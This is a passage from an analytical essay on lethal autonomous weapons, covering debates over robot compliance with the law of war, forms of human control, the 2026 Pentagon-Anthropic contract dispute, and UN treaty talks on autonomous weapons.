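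His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey in which the US Army's medical service questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought they should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. More than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

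The survey is good evidence that comparing robots with an ideal soldier would be unfair. But it covers one war, mostly measures attitudes and admitted misconduct rather than unlawful killings, and contains no information about robots. Much of the mistreatment it records happens when troops search houses or guard detainees, and a drone that replaces an artillery barrage would not prevent that mistreatment.

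The roboticist Noel Sharkey accepts that soldiers commit crimes but doubts that robots can do what Arkin hopes. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argues that robots lack sensors that can distinguish civilians from fighters, and that programmers have no usable definition to give them, because the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant. Even with perfect sensors, a robot would need to understand why people behave as they do. His examples include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Arkin's ethical governor could stop a robot from firing on a cemetery marked on its map, but recognizing a burial in an unmarked field would require the understanding that Sharkey thinks robots lack.

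In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro argues that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement, as a trial does, so better sensors and a lower error rate would not make a machine a lawful decision-maker. This is close to the argument from dignity and faces the same difficulty, which is that officers sometimes have no time to reflect. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch adds that soldiers sometimes spare people out of compassion, or refuse to fire on their own population, and that removing emotion would remove this restraint as well as anger.

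Arkin also compares robots with soldiers who work without robotic help. An army could give soldiers the same sensors and warnings while leaving the decision to them, and a remotely operated drone already lets its pilot hold fire without risking his life. An unsupervised robot would be worth using only if it did better than a human with these tools, at least where there is time for a human to decide. Arkin has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet the law's requirements, but opposes a permanent ban.

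No public study has compared how often autonomous weapons and soldiers break the law of war in similar fighting. Bondar's figures measure how often drones hit what their pilots aimed at, so a drone that hits a wounded man, whom the law protects, would still count as accurate.

Arkin's prediction is about what robots do in real wars, so testing it would require a record of their mistakes. The information needed for a proper comparison may not exist. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office review of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Some projects were still at an early stage. Military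 Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Can limits on target, place and time replace moral considerations?

A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described three types of control over autonomous weapons. People can restrict what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. They can control its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains that armed forces need a combination of these, and argues that earlier decisions cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use.

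For some weapons, the first two types of control are mostly sufficient. A missile in flight cannot surrender or be wounded. A ship's gun that fires only on objects with a missile's speed and course, far from air routes, does not need to represent anything about people. Its makers still have to stop it from mistaking an aircraft for a missile, but that is a detection problem.

It is less clear whether a radar-hunting munition can be left unsupervised. Some types of radar are always military, so the crew can approve them as targets in advance, but people may live near them. In a desert or at sea, limits on area and time can make harm to civilians very unlikely. If the search area includes a town, the munition would have to detect civilians near the radar and break off the attack, or a person would have to check. A radar on a lorry could be on a hilltop or beside a school when the munition finds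 it, and a tighter time limit helps only by giving the lorry less time to move.

Limits on place or time cannot do the same for a weapon that attacks people. A fighter can be wounded in an empty desert as well as in a town, and a soldier can surrender a minute after a commander has correctly identified him as an enemy. If nobody can intervene, the weapon must recognise these changes itself. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow argues that failing to recognise surrender need not rule out a weapon if the enemy has little time to surrender between launch and impact. Artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either. The objection becomes serious when a weapon searches for hours, because the people it attacks have plenty of time to surrender.

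By this reasoning, a drone that loses its link two seconds before impact is not much worse than a shell, but one that follows a marked soldier for ten minutes without a link is, because a pilot could have seen him drop his rifle in that time.

Weapons usually have a safe default, which is to hold their fire, but the ship's gun does not, and neither does the robot treating the patient with low blood sugar. An attacking drone that breaks off whenever it is unsure may lose the target, but this is often acceptable. Commanders could also adopt Burri's approach and give the drone a sufficient condition for attacking, such as that the person is firing a weapon at that moment. Somebody who is shooting has not surrendered and is not too badly wounded to fight. Under this condition, the drone would spare many lawful targets, and it would still have to check for civilians nearby.

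A weapon that recognises protected people can also be deceived. If it spared everyone who raised both hands, attackers could raise theirs until they were close enough to shoot. The law forbids fighters to kill by pretending to surrender. Human soldiers face the same trick, but they can learn from one ambush what to look for in the next. The weapon's designers would have to decide how much risk their own side should accept to spare people whose surrender is probably genuine.

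So a weapon that seeks out and attacks people without supervision needs internal moral considerations, at least in the simple form of recognising when a person has gained protection and stopping the attack, while an anti-missile gun in open waters does not. This conclusion assumes that such a weapon may be used if it recognises protected people well enough, which the ICRC denies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

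American officials have also argued with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, about who may set a weapon's limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, while Hegseth tried to class Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label that exists to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the Pentagon's actions to February and March 2026 and calls them unprecedented.

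Anthropic objected largely because of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but current models were not dependable enough to control them. The government argues that elected leaders and the military chain of command, not a contractor, should decide how the country fights. The June memorandum therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a military AI system, and makes commanders responsible for using AI lawfully.

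A company that could switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to anyone in the chain of command. But the company may understand best how its model fails, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires somebody who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. If the company has no say over how its model is used, the armed forces have to acquire that understanding themselves, which makes the empty posts in the Pentagon's oversight office more worrying.

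The dispute concerned weapons that act alone, but language models can influence attacks without controlling a weapon. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting, states that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A single team checking them around the clock would have had less than a minute and a half for each, but several teams presumably shared the work, so the checks were not necessarily superficial.

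### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus.

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict, and would strictly restrict the rest. Its proposed restrictions resemble the limits in the table of weapons: only military objects as targets, limits on area and duration, use only where civilians are absent, and a human able to intervene in time. The treaty would therefore allow a ship's gun to shoot down missiles, but would prohibit a drone that targets people, even if it recognised surrender perfectly.

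About a hundred states support binding rules, though many of them would ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that, before the review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a treaty. Supporters argue that nobody can be properly accountable for attacks by autonomous weapons and that the weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals.

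The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The American and Russian governments have long maintained that the existing law of war is adequate. American officials add that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians, which makes Arkin's hope part of official policy. The ICRC replies that states interpret the existing law differently, so relying on it leaves the main questions open.

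A group of government experts met in March and again around the beginning of September 2026 to finish a draft. Glavcom, relaying the Washington Post, cites three unnamed sources who said the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours of the last day getting provisions removed. These included requirements that AI systems behave predictably and reliably, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The group reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding.

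The review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations the month before.

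Russia did most to slow the UN talks on limiting autonomous weapons, according to the Guardian's account as reported in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The same article lists Ukraine, which has more experience of recent drone warfare than almost any other country, among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol.

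Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a binding agreement again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and if they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not cover two of the countries most likely to build such weapons.
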